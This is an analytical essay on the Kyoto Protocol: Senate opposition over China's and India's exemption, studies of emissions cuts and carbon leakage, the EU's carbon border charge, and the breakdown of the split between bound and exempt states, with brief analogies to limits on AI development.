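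The best evidence that the exemption mattered is how the treaty's natural supporters behaved. Kerry, Baucus, Joseph Lieberman and the Rhode Island Republican John Chafee all accepted the science and wanted international action, yet they voted for a resolution that ruled out a treaty like Kyoto. Byrd, whose views on climate change were close to theirs, threatened to help defeat a treaty that exempted China. Clinton had good reason to want ratification, but said publicly that he would seek it only if developing countries participated. Kemp quoted the AFL-CIO's leaders as saying that an agreement could not work unless developing nations accepted the same commitments as the United States, and many Democrats would have found it hard to vote against the unions on jobs.

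So Kyoto as written could not have won the 67 Senate votes it needed. The evidence is less favorable to the usual explanation, which implies that Kyoto could have won those votes if China and India had not been exempt.

Republicans held about 55 of the 100 seats during the years when Clinton could have submitted the treaty, so he would have needed about 22 of them even if every Democrat had voted for it. Thirteen Republicans made statements in the 1997 debate. At least ten of them questioned the science, and only Chafee argued that the world needed legally binding limits. These thirteen were not a random sample, since senators with strong objections had more reason to speak. But the treaty needed the support of two in five Republicans, and with only one advocate among these thirteen, it was unlikely to pass.

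Industry groups also wanted more than limits on developing countries. In November 1996, 18 farm and food organizations asked Clinton to withdraw his support for binding limits until scientists agreed more firmly that the limits were justified. The organizations also complained that developing countries would be exempt, but including those countries would not have met their main demand. The National Association of Manufacturers put more weight on the exemption and warned that restrictions in the US would drive investment to developing countries. This evidence does not show how many votes the lobbying changed, because many of the senators who repeated these arguments came from states that depended on coal, farming or heavy industry and might have opposed the treaty anyway.

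American limits that did not depend on a treaty offer one way to separate the two explanations. In 1993, two years before the Berlin Mandate, the Senate replaced Clinton's energy tax with a small increase in fuel tax. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to cut emissions by 17 percent from their 2005 level by 2020, but the Senate never voted on it. These tests are imperfect because a domestic limit also leaves China unrestricted, and opponents objected to that. Bush's refusal to regulate power plants is better evidence. He cited electricity prices, the importance of coal, the law and the state of the science, and did not mention other countries. Since he rejected a domestic limit on those grounds, he was unlikely to accept an international one just because China had joined it.

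The exemption was enough on its own to keep the United States out, but the country would probably have stayed out without it. The exemption also united a Senate that was divided over the cost and the science, because it gave senators who opposed any limit an argument that supporters of a treaty shared.

### Could slower schedules for China and India have passed?

In hindsight, it seems an obvious compromise would have been to give China and India binding limits that were looser than the American limit or started later. Senators' statements on the first Byrd-Hagel test suggest they would have judged looser limits differently from later ones.

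| Terms for China and India | Byrd | Kerry | McConnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to negotiate limits later | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A binding limit that starts after 2012 | Fails | Might pass | Fails |
| A looser binding limit for 2008 to 2012 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The same limit and dates as the United States | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A leader-first limit, shown in the second row, would not have met the resolution's wording, because the Senate wanted developing countries' commitments to fall in the same period as America's. Even a firm commitment to start in 2013 would have been a year too late. On Joseph Lieberman's reading, such a limit could have met the wording if developing countries' reductions began by 2012.

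The looser limit in the third row was the most promising. Murkowski cited a forecast that China's emissions would grow to 185 percent above their 1990 level, apparently by 2015. Steady growth at that rate would take them to about 2.3 times the 1990 level in 2010. If the treaty had capped China at twice its 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012, while the United States had to average 7 percent below its own, China would have had to emit about 13 percent less than forecast. That would have been a real restriction, though China could still have doubled its emissions. Byrd had asked for something like this, but Kyl or McConnell would have seen it as permission for China to grow at America's expense.

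China also had to agree, and it had refused. A generous allowance would have given it a reason to join. With a cap of 2.5 times its 1990 emissions, China could have emitted as much as forecast and sold the surplus to American companies. Kerry and Byrd both hoped that trading would attract developing countries. But a more generous allowance would also have restricted China less and sent it more American money, which would have lost the treaty votes in the Senate. Ford had already described the treaty as "a massive foreign aid package paid for with American jobs", before any such payment was on offer.

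Even if the treaty had bound China and India, it would have had to pass the second test. The resolution did not define "serious harm", so any senator could decide that the cost was too high. Emissions trading would have lowered the cost, but Hagel opposed it outright, and Roberts disliked the idea of an international body tracking American fuel use. Chafee and Joseph Lieberman considered trading essential, so the treaty's supporters could not drop it to win over Hagel and Roberts.

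Kyoto needed 67 votes in the Senate, and any new laws required to carry it out would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress. Barack Obama later avoided a Senate vote on the Paris Agreement by joining it through executive action. Clinton could not easily have done the same with Kyoto, because his officials had promised senators that the binding limits would not take effect without the Senate's consent.

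## Did the limits cut emissions or move them abroad?

All 36 states that stayed bound by Kyoto met their limits for 2008 to 2012, but this is weak evidence that the limits cut emissions, because as a group the states had far more allowances than they needed. The limits probably did reduce emissions in the bound states, by roughly 7 percent, although one careful study found no lasting effect in any large Western country. Part of the reduction, probably less than half, came from emissions moving to unbound states.

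Compliance, domestic cuts and effects abroad each need their own evidence. A state can comply without changing anything, and a limit that cuts emissions at home can raise them elsewhere. Any limit that binds only the leading states risks similar displacement, including one on AI development.

### Full compliance, with help

The final figures on emissions and credits came out only at the end of 2015, three years after the period ended. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used them to check whether states had met their limits. Twenty-seven of the 36 states kept within their limits without credits. The other nine exceeded theirs and used credits to make up the difference, as the rules allowed.

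The other two states in Annex B are the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which left before anyone could rule on whether its total emissions met its limit. A state that expected to miss its limit could leave, so full compliance among those that stayed is less surprising.

Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes (Gt) a year less than their limits allowed. Hot air, the surplus held by Russia, Ukraine and other former Soviet-bloc states, accounted for 2.2 Gt of that. The accounting rules for forests and other land reduced the group's total by another 0.4 Gt a year.

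Shishlov and colleagues point out that no single one of these factors would have put the group over its limit, but adding up their estimates shows that some combinations would have.

| Way of counting | Group's result, Gt a year |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 2.4 below the limit |
| Without the land-use rules | 2.0 below |
| With the United States and Canada | 1.4 below |
| Without hot air | 0.2 below |
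| Without hot air or the land-use rules | 0.2 above |
| Without hot air, and with the United States and Canada | 0.8 above |

These results leave out the credits from projects in developing countries. Those credits came to about 0.3 Gt a year, which would have covered a gap of 0.2 Gt but not one of 0.8 Gt.

So the group as a whole had to do little to meet the limits, though nine states had to obtain credits. Buying allowances did not always mean that someone else had cut emissions. If the state in the earlier example covered its extra 25 Mt with Russian hot air, it complied in full without anyone emitting less.

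### What would have happened without Kyoto?

*International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) cites a UN figure that emissions in 37 countries fell by 22 percent, when Kyoto had aimed for about 5 percent. The fall is measured from 1990, so it includes the collapse of Soviet industry, which happened years before governments wrote the treaty. Kyoto's own effect is the difference between what the bound states emitted and what they would have emitted without the treaty, and the latter can't be observed.

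The obvious substitute is a comparison with states that had no limits. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) compared states with and without limits among 40 countries that produced more than 80 percent of the world's emissions. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, carbon dioxide emissions per person grew by 20 percent in the states without limits and by 4 percent in those with them. Much of that gap reflects faster economic growth in countries such as China and India. After allowing for growth in output and population, they found that countries with a Kyoto limit had emissions about 8 percent lower than expected.

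The groups differed in more than growth. A government that expected its emissions to fall anyway risked little by ratifying, so the ratifiers might have had lower emissions even if the treaty did nothing. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which make a state more or less likely to accept a Kyoto limit but have no effect of their own on emissions.

The study mainly used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide, to predict which states had a Kyoto limit. Members were about 44 percentage points more likely to have one. Joining the court does not itself cut emissions, so if emissions fell in the states whose membership predicted a limit, the limit is a plausible cause. Using this method, the study estimated that the limits reduced emissions by about 7 percent.

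The court is a clever choice, but states did not join it at random either. Most members with Kyoto limits were European, so anything else that held down European emissions in those years could be mistaken for an effect of Kyoto. The data also end in 2007, a year before the limits began to apply, so the estimate can cover only what governments did in advance.

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that estimates of this kind are spurious. Before 1997, emissions were already growing faster in unbound states than in bound ones. A method that assumes the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel will wrongly attribute the continuation of that trend to the treaty.

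Their alternative, the synthetic control method, builds a separate comparison for each country. To judge Germany, for example, they look for a blend of places without Kyoto limits whose combined emissions tracked Germany's before Kyoto. The blend might be half Ohio, a third New York and the rest Oregon. If Germany's emissions then drop below the blend's, the gap is the estimated effect of the limits.

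Almer and Winkler built these blends first from unbound countries and then from American states, which they preferred because the states' emissions had tracked those of the bound countries much more closely. They also tried three starting dates: the Protocol's adoption, each country's ratification, and the entry into force. They found no significant, lasting effect in any of the 15 large Western countries they studied.

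The method detected the large drop in Poland's emissions after the Soviet bloc collapsed, but a 7 percent reduction is much harder to detect. No blend matches a country perfectly, so a gap of that size in one country could easily be a matching error. The same gap in 15 countries at once would be harder to dismiss, but this study tested each country separately. American states were also not an ideal comparison, because California and some others adopted their own climate policies.

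Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a version of the method that can handle many bound states together, and found that their emissions were about 7 percent below the estimate for a world without Kyoto. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Maamoun's data covered 153 countries from 1995 to 2012. That period includes the years when the limits applied, but also the 2009 recession, which hit rich countries harder than China or India. The result therefore depends on how well the method separates the effect of the recession from that of the treaty.

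Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reduction of about 9 percent, but their estimate is poor evidence about binding limits. They count every state that ratified Kyoto as treated, whether or not it had a limit. The first countries to enter the treated group are therefore Fiji and the Maldives, which had no limits, and China enters in 2002 alongside New Zealand, although only New Zealand had one. They also write that all countries have ratified, although the United States never did. Their estimate may reflect something that early ratifiers had in common, but it cannot isolate the effect of a numerical limit. They found no clear effect for the second round of limits, from 2013 to 2020.

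Maamoun's 7 percent is the best of these estimates because it covers the right years and does not rely on parallel trends. It is still uncertain, both because of the recession and because relocation could inflate it. If a factory moves from Germany to India because of the limits, emissions fall in the bound group and rise in the comparison group. The measured gap then counts the factory twice, even though global emissions have not fallen.

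### How much of the cut leaked?

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions that the limits cause in unbound states, divided by the cut they cause in bound ones. If the limits cut emissions by 100 Mt in Europe and Japan and raise them by 20 Mt in China and India, the rate is 20 percent and the world emits 80 Mt less. At 100 percent, the limits do not reduce global emissions. The rate can exceed 100 percent if production moves to dirtier plants, for example if a European steel mill that emitted 10 Mt closes and a mill in an unbound state that emits 13 Mt replaces it.

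Limits can cause leakage in two main ways. Carbon-intensive production can move abroad, as senators feared in 1997. And when the bound states burn less coal and oil, world prices can fall, leading other countries to burn more. Studies of Kyoto's leakage have mostly used trade data, which show the movement of production but not the effect of cheaper fuel, so the studies may underestimate total leakage.

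Early simulations of leakage disagreed widely. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) lists rates from 5 to 40 percent, and one of 130 percent. The results depended heavily on each model's assumptions, so they did little to settle whether the limits would cut emissions or move them abroad.

Most of the growth in exempt states' emissions would have happened without Kyoto, so it doesn't measure leakage either. A better indicator is a country's carbon footprint, which is its own emissions plus those from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. A footprint can differ greatly from domestic emissions. In 2007 Switzerland's net imports embodied about one and a half times as much carbon dioxide as the country emitted at home. If Kyoto only moved factories abroad, the bound states' own emissions would fall while their footprints stayed the same.

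In their footprint study, Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto limits reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce carbon footprints. Net imports of carbon rose by an amount equal to about 17 percent of domestic emissions. In their preferred calculation, footprints grew by almost 9 percent, though that result was only weakly significant. Taken literally, these figures imply a leakage rate above 100 percent.

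Aichele and Felbermayr also studied trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries, and those results point to much less leakage. They estimated that a bound state imported about 8 percent more embodied carbon from an unbound state than it would have without its limit. They found robust evidence of leakage in at least five industries, including basic metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood.

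An 8 percent rise in imported carbon offsets only part of a 7 percent domestic cut when a country's imports embody much less carbon than it emits. Without Kyoto, a hypothetical country would have emitted 100 Mt and imported goods embodying 20 Mt from states without limits. A 7 percent cut saves 7 Mt at home, and 8 percent more imported carbon adds 1.6 Mt abroad, a leakage rate of about 23 percent. If the country's exports to those states also embodied 20 Mt and fell by 8 percent, and producers there replaced them with equally carbon-intensive goods, the rate would be about 46 percent.

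These trade estimates are more convincing than the footprint estimates because they can compare a country's trade with bound and unbound partners in the same year, which rules out many other explanations for changes in its trade.

Hartl (2019), in *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance*, applied a similar method to data that also covered services. Hartl found that Kyoto worsened the bound states' carbon trade balance with unbound states by a total of 705 Mt between 2002 and 2009, or about 88 Mt a year. Bound states then emitted very roughly 8 Gt of carbon dioxide a year. If Kyoto had cut their emissions by 7 percent, the saving would have been about 600 Mt a year, and the 88 Mt would represent a leakage rate of about 15 percent.

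Even that may be too high. Hartl found by far the strongest effect, about 20 percent, in the ten eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, compared with 3 percent in the older EU members and 5 percent in the other bound states. Most of the ten had limits well above their likely emissions, so Kyoto gave their factories almost no reason to leave. Joining the EU, which required them to adopt its environmental rules, is a more likely explanation. But the ten countries traded relatively little and accounted for only about 14 percent of the estimated total.

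Two common criticisms of Kyoto, that it achieved nothing and that it drove industry abroad, are hard to reconcile, because a limit that costs factories nothing gives them no reason to move. If Almer and Winkler are right that Kyoto had no effect on the large Western emitters, most of the apparent leakage must have had some other cause.

### China's entry into the World Trade Organization

Rich countries' carbon-heavy imports would have boomed even without Kyoto, because China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, shortly before most of the bound states ratified the protocol in 2002. WTO membership gave Chinese exporters more secure access to foreign markets, and China made many of its exports with coal power. The share of the world's emissions embodied in trade stayed near 9 percent from 1995 until China joined the WTO, then rose to 15 percent by 2007.

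When Aichele and Felbermayr removed China from the sample, their footprint results barely changed, and net carbon imports still rose by about 16 percent of domestic emissions. But this removes only China's own emissions and footprint from the data. Germany's imports still include the steel it buys from China, so the check does not rule out the WTO explanation.

A better test is whether China's trade shifted toward the bound states. If Kyoto had pushed production to China, China's carbon exports to Europe and Japan should have grown faster than its carbon exports to countries without limits. Hartl found no such difference in China's carbon trade balance, but did find one for the United States, whose balance improved more with bound states than with unbound ones. By staying out, the United States may have gained some of the production that senators had expected it to lose.

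Kyoto also seems to explain little of the growth in the bound states' net imports of carbon from unbound states. These imports rose from about 101 Mt in 2002 to 607 Mt in 2008. By Hartl's estimate, the part due to Kyoto rose from 77 to 153 Mt, and this 76 Mt rise is only about 15 percent of the total increase. China's export boom probably accounts for the largest share of the rest.

In *Climate Change Policy and Patterns of International Trade*, Wang (2019) compared American imports from bound and unbound states in more than 200 industries from 1990 to 2010. Bound states came to sell relatively less to the United States in industries with high emissions. This pattern was absent before governments adopted the Protocol and emerged as they signed and ratified it, so an older specialization in clean industries is an unlikely cause. But Wang found little sign that unbound exporters had moved into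 the dirtier industries. American producers might have taken over some of the bound states' sales, which import data alone would not show.

The EU's emissions trading system is a more direct test because it put a price on carbon from heavy industry starting in 2005. Wang cites Reinaud's 2008 finding that the system had caused no leakage in the aluminum industry. This is weak evidence that stricter limits would not cause leakage, since the system was new and European factories received most of their allowances free. Aichele and Felbermayr describe a 2008 World Bank study as finding no leakage from carbon taxes, but Wang thinks the same study suggests there may have been some.

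### The EU's charge at the border

Free allowances gave factories less reason to leave Europe, but they also spared the EU's largest polluters much of the cost of its climate policy. The EU is now replacing the allowances with a charge on imports. The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* says the charge is meant to make the price of imports reflect the carbon emitted in producing them. After a trial phase from 2023 to 2025, the charge took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers iron and steel, cement, fertilizers, aluminum, electricity and hydrogen.

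Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, priced to follow the EU's own carbon price. The certificate price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide (Carew, 2026, *CBAM Certificate Index ends second quarter at €75.28 per tCO2e*). If making a tonne of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be about €151. If the steelmaker had already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer could deduct €40 and pay €111.

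Importers do not yet owe the full charge, which rises only as European producers lose their free allowances. They have paid nothing so far. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on February 1, 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*).

The deduction gives other governments a reason to put their own price on carbon, since the money would otherwise go to the EU. In November 2026 the EU set detailed rules for it and explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*), although Turkey never had a Kyoto limit.

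A charge that applies to raw steel but not to finished steel goods can itself cause leakage, because manufacturers can avoid it by making the goods outside the EU. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from January 2028. According to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", and both sides must still formally adopt it.

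Other gaps are harder to close. A foreign steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without reducing its emissions. European producers still face rivals with no carbon price when they sell outside the EU. The charge also does nothing about leakage through cheaper fuel.

The European Parliament's *Economic assessment of Carbon Leakage and Carbon Border Adjustment* (2020) puts the carbon dioxide in the EU's net imports at more than 700 Mt, and calls the EU the world's largest importer of such emissions. Most of this is probably ordinary trade rather than leakage, since Hartl attributed only about 88 Mt a year to Kyoto across all the bound states. The carbon border charge applies to covered imports whether or not the EU's climate policy caused the production to move.

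This is a large part of why exporting countries object. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticized the charge as unilateral, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Many critics consider it unfair to developing countries and a constraint on their industrial growth, and the dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Kyoto set no limit for Indian steelmakers, but their European customers now have to pay for the carbon in the steel they import. The EU could impose the charge without India's consent because it controls access to its own market. The complaint resembles the entrenchment objection to AI limits, since countries that industrialized later must meet a standard that an earlier industrializer wrote.

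## Why did the division between bound and exempt states break down?

Both bound and exempt states contributed to the breakdown. The United States never joined, Canada left, and several other bound states refused a second round of limits while their largest competitors had none. Most exempt states wanted to stay exempt, and the few that asked for a limit had great difficulty getting one. From 2013 the limits covered less than a sixth of the world's emissions.

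According to *A Tale of Two Architectures* (2012), governments meant the system of binding targets to last, and expected a second and then a third commitment period to follow the first.

### What the American exit gave to other states

Kyoto could take effect only if Annex I states with at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for 36 percent, so after President Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, other holdouts with a combined share of about 9 percent could block it. Russia, with about 17 percent, could do so alone. Japan, with 8.5 percent, could not until Australia, with 2 percent, also rejected the treaty soon afterward.

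These states used their position at talks in Bonn in July 2001 and in Marrakesh that autumn. Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent (2003) recount in *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* that Japan, Russia, Canada and Australia held out against each compromise text until the others improved it. The EU gave up its demand that states make at least half of their cuts at home. It also wanted strong penalties, but Japan insisted on deciding later whether they would be legally binding, so their legal force was still in doubt when the parties adopted the compliance rules in 2005.

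The most valuable concessions concerned forests. A state could count the carbon its managed forests absorbed, up to a negotiated ceiling. Japan, whose target was a 6 percent cut from 1990 emissions, had a ceiling of about 48 Mt of carbon dioxide a year, nearly 4 percent of those emissions. Canada's was about 44 Mt a year, or more than 7 percent. Russia received about 65 Mt in Bonn, where it held up the talks for a day to demand twice as much. It got almost double in Marrakesh. The parties also agreed that a state with poor forest data could still sell allowances, because Russia apparently could not meet the reporting standard.

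Dessai and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate by den Elzen and de Moor that the expected cut in emissions had shrunk by more than four-fifths since before the talks. The American exit accounted for about five-sixths of that loss, and the concessions that the remaining states agreed to in order to save the treaty accounted for the rest.

Russia still took three years to ratify. The American exit had given it a veto but also removed the largest likely buyer of its surplus allowances, so it had less to gain from the treaty than in 1997. By March 2003, 105 countries had ratified, but the Annex I states among them accounted for only 43.9 percent of Annex I emissions. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's chances. Russia ratified that November.

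### Canada leaves

Canada's target was to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. On December 12, 2011, the day after a UN climate conference in Durban, environment minister Peter Kent announced that Canada would withdraw. His main reason, according to DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011), was that no climate treaty could succeed without limiting the United States and China, the two largest emitters. International Business Times' *Canada Out of Kyoto Protocol, Cites Failure of Climate Change Treaty* reports that he also said Kyoto's limits had covered less than 30 percent of global emissions before that week and now covered less than 13 percent.

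Kent was right about the gaps in coverage, but they do not explain why Canada left when it did. When Canada ratified in December 2002, the United States had already rejected the protocol and China was already exempt from its limits. China's emissions had more than doubled by the time Canada left, which strengthened the argument, but by then Canada also could not meet its own target through domestic cuts. The previous Liberal government had done little to implement the treaty, and Kent said his Conservative government had made clear since 2006 that it would not implement it.

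*Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, reports Kent's claim that leaving would save $14 billion in penalties. Kyoto had no fines, so this can only have been the cost of buying credits. Canada was heading for an excess of roughly 700 Mt over the five years, so $14 billion works out to about $20 a tonne. Credits from projects in developing countries were selling for less than half of that in late 2011, so Canada could probably have complied for much less. It would still have paid billions of dollars to other countries while the United States, its main trading partner, had no limit.

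The withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada avoided any ruling on its excess emissions and the deduction that would have followed.

### A second period without Japan, Russia and New Zealand

Japan and Russia could avoid a new target without withdrawing from the Protocol, because any new target required their consent. In 2010 both countries and Canada said they would not accept one, the Mail & Guardian reported. New Zealand hesitated until November 2012, when it chose a voluntary pledge outside Kyoto.

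*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) gives the continued absence of the United States and the growing share of emissions from Brazil, China and India as two important reasons for these states' reluctance. The United States was another rich state that had broken its promise, while the growth in the other three countries' share was a consequence of their exemption. A graduation rule might have dealt with that growth, but it could not have brought in the United States. Japan would have been bound by limits that applied to neither its largest ally nor its fastest-growing neighbour, China.

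The remaining bound states agreed on new limits in Doha in December 2012, three weeks before the second period began. The Doha Amendment covered 2013 to 2020 and set an overall cut of 18 percent from 1990 levels for a much smaller group: the EU and its members, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and a few others. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, or 144 of 192, so at least 100 exempt states had to formally accept limits that would not apply to them. The bound states were slow too, and the EU did not formally accept the amendment until December 2017.

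The 144th acceptance arrived in October 2020, and the amendment entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period it governed. The delay mattered less in practice because the parties had agreed in Doha that states could apply the limits in the meantime, and EU law already bound the EU's members. Still, in the eight years after Doha, almost no government was in a hurry to make the limits legally binding.

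### Rich states on the exempt list

Annex I changed only slightly. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* counts six additions (Croatia, Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and Slovenia), besides the replacement of Czechoslovakia by its two successor states. All six are small European countries, and Malta and Cyprus had already joined the EU when they were added. Because there was no income or emissions threshold for moving countries between the two groups, the list matched countries' actual incomes and emissions less and less over time.

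Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996. During the Kyoto talks the EU demanded that all OECD members accept commitments. Mexico rejected any link between membership of an organization and duties under the climate convention, and South Korea pointed out that it was legally an exempt state. Both were correct about the law, but by 2012 South Korea emitted about 12 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year, well above the EU average, and still had no binding limit, unlike Portugal.

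Getting off the list was hard as well. Turkey's original listing obliged it to help pay for climate measures in developing countries, which in principle included Saudi Arabia, where income per head was about twice Turkey's. Turkey refused to join the convention on those terms. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed removing it from both annexes, but the EU and Australia wanted Turkey to take on some commitment first. Only in 2001 did the parties agree that Turkey would stay in Annex I without having to pay. Some states had opposed removing Turkey because it would set a precedent, which was also the main worry when exempt states asked to join the list.

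### Argentina's formula

Argentina hosted the UN climate conference of November 1998 and put voluntary targets for developing countries on the draft agenda. The other developing countries objected, and the Argentine minister who presided over the conference removed the item and proposed informal talks instead. Kellett and Carpenter, in *Inching Forward at the Climate Talks in Buenos Aires*, describe a furious response led by China, which told the minister to stay neutral and not to arrange such talks. Many developing countries feared that voluntary targets would lead to compulsory ones or become a condition of aid, but President Menem still promised that Argentina would adopt a target.

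His officials then had to design one for an economy that was hard to predict. Farming produced more than 40 percent of Argentina's emissions and depended more on world prices than on national output. A technical team tested three kinds of cap against nine forecasts for 2008 to 2012, as Bouille and Girardin describe in *Learning from the Argentine Voluntary Commitment*. The table gives five of the forecasts. A positive number is the cut Argentina would have to make, as a percentage of its expected emissions, and a negative number is a surplus it could sell without doing anything.

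| Forecast | Fixed cap | Cap proportional to GDP | Cap proportional to the square root of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low GDP, low farm output | −5.0 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Low GDP, high farm output | 1.9 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Medium GDP, high farm output | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| High GDP, low farm output | 13.1 | −6.1 | 4.1 |
| High GDP, high farm output | 17.9 | −0.2 | 9.4 |

A fixed cap would have been hard to meet in a boom and would have created surplus allowances, or "hot air", in a slump. A cap that rose in step with GDP worked badly whenever farming and the rest of the economy moved in different directions. A cap tied to the square root of GDP rises more slowly than output, so if GDP grows by 21 percent, permitted emissions grow by 10 percent. This formula produced a cut of between 2 and 10 percent in all nine forecasts. The team had chosen it because it gave that result, and it would not have suited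 most other countries. Still, it was a stricter limit than Russia's, which required no cut.

Argentina wanted to accept an emissions target and trade allowances with the bound states while remaining outside Annex I, an arrangement its officials called a "third way". The Protocol did not allow this, and the parties could not amend it before it entered into force. If Argentina had joined Annex I instead, it would have lost access to the Clean Development Mechanism and might have put its development aid at risk. The parties never accepted or rejected the target, and the Argentine government that took office in December 1999 dropped it.

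Bouille and Girardin doubt that the target was wise. They trace it mainly to Menem's wish for a close alliance with Washington, and note that few people outside the government supported it. Argentina's economy then collapsed, and all nine forecasts proved too optimistic. This partly supports the developing countries' caution about fixed promises, although the slump would have made a target easier to meet.

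### Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I in April 1999, in a letter circulated by the climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 1999). It eventually used the convention's clause for volunteers instead, and became an Annex I party for Kyoto's purposes when the Protocol took effect for it on September 17, 2009. The next day it requested a limit of 100 percent of its base-year emissions (UNFCCC, *Proposal from Kazakhstan to amend Annex B to the Kyoto Protocol*, 2010). But the secretariat had to circulate such proposals six months before the meeting that would vote on them, and the next meeting was less than three months away. Kazakhstan never had a limit for the first period, but it got one for the second at Doha.

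Belarus got further but still failed to gain a binding limit. It was already in Annex I and lacked only a Kyoto target. In November 2006 the parties unanimously adopted an amendment giving it a limit of 92 percent. This amendment too needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties to take effect. The United Nations' *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol*, which tracks the acceptances, lists only 30, including China, India and Russia but hardly any EU members. Turkey accepted in October 2017, nearly five years after the period covered by the limit had ended.

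There was good reason to hesitate, because emissions in both countries had fallen steeply with the end of the Soviet economy, and the limits they wanted would have given them surplus allowances, known as "hot air", to sell. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, attributes the difficulties of such states to burdensome procedures, political disputes and concern about this surplus. But she argues for easier procedures, because new members could help to bridge the gap between bound and exempt states. Russia had sponsored talks on the same idea. BNA's *Proposal for Kyoto 'Voluntary Commitments' Sparks Debate on Role of Developing States* (2007) reports participants saying in May 2007 that its chances were improving, but the parties did not adopt it.

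An easier procedure for joining the bound states would have admitted Belarus and Kazakhstan, and perhaps Argentina, but their combined emissions were small. It would not have brought in states that preferred to remain exempt.

### The growth of emissions in China and India

The following figures are rounded and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Each cell gives the national total, with the amount per person in brackets.

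| Country | 1997 | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.5 Gt (2.8 t) | 5.9 Gt (4.5 t) | 12.3 Gt (8.7 t) |
| India | 0.9 Gt (0.9 t) | 1.2 Gt (1.0 t) | 3.2 Gt (2.2 t) |
| United States | 5.7 Gt (21 t) | 6.1 Gt (21 t) | 4.9 Gt (14 t) |

When governments adopted Kyoto, the average person in China emitted about a seventh as much as the average American, and China's exemption was easy to defend. China became the world's largest emitter in 2006, a year after the Protocol entered into force. Between 2005 and 2012 its emissions grew by nearly 0.6 Gt a year. Kyoto's limits probably reduced the bound states' emissions by about that amount in total, so one year's growth in China's emissions was enough to cancel the reduction.

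Unlike China's, India's emissions per person remain less than half the world average, although its total emissions have more than tripled since 1997. If Kyoto had required a state to accept a limit once its emissions per person reached the world average, which was about 4.5 tonnes in 2005, China would have had to accept one at about the time the treaty entered into force, and India would still be exempt today. American senators usually treated the two countries as a single case, which hid this difference. The exempt states also had reasons to present a common front, since India's strong claim to exemption helped protect China's weaker one.

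### Did the two lists harden the blocs?

Rich and poor countries would have disagreed about climate policy even without the annexes. It is harder to tell whether the annexes made the disagreement worse. Paula Castro, a political scientist in Zurich, has studied that question with two sets of colleagues.

*Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) uses published summaries of the climate talks from December 2007 to December 2009 to count how often each country openly supported statements by nine others, including the United States, Russia, China and India. It finds that Annex I members supported one another more and most of the exempt states less, even after allowing for income, emissions, education and other differences.

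A further test compared each country only with the most similar ones on the other list. Annex I membership raised the share of a country's statements that supported Russia by about 5 percentage points and lowered the share that supported India by about 3. The effects for the EU, the United States and China were not statistically significant. Only seven or eight Annex I members resembled any exempt state closely enough for this test, so the results are suggestive at best.

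*The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) analyzes 58,461 exchanges between countries from 1995 to 2013, each coded as cooperative or hostile. Exchanges between two countries on the same list were 7 to 27 percent more likely to be cooperative, depending on the list and the topic. The exempt states ranged from oil exporters to islands worried about rising seas, yet they cooperated with one another more than the richer and more similar Annex I states did. They were most united on cutting emissions, where they had an exemption to lose.

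Castro and Kammerer also tested whether delegates who spend years in the same bloc come to share an identity. If so, cooperation within each list should have risen steadily, but it did not. The value of the exemption therefore seems a better explanation than loyalty to the group.

Developing countries had negotiated together as the Group of 77 since 1964, and nearly all its members were exempt, so the effect of the annexes is hard to separate from that of the older alliance. When Castro and Kammerer accounted for membership in the group, the effect of the annexes weakened but did not disappear. The annexes probably hardened an old division by giving developing countries an exemption to defend.

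### Did leading by example work?

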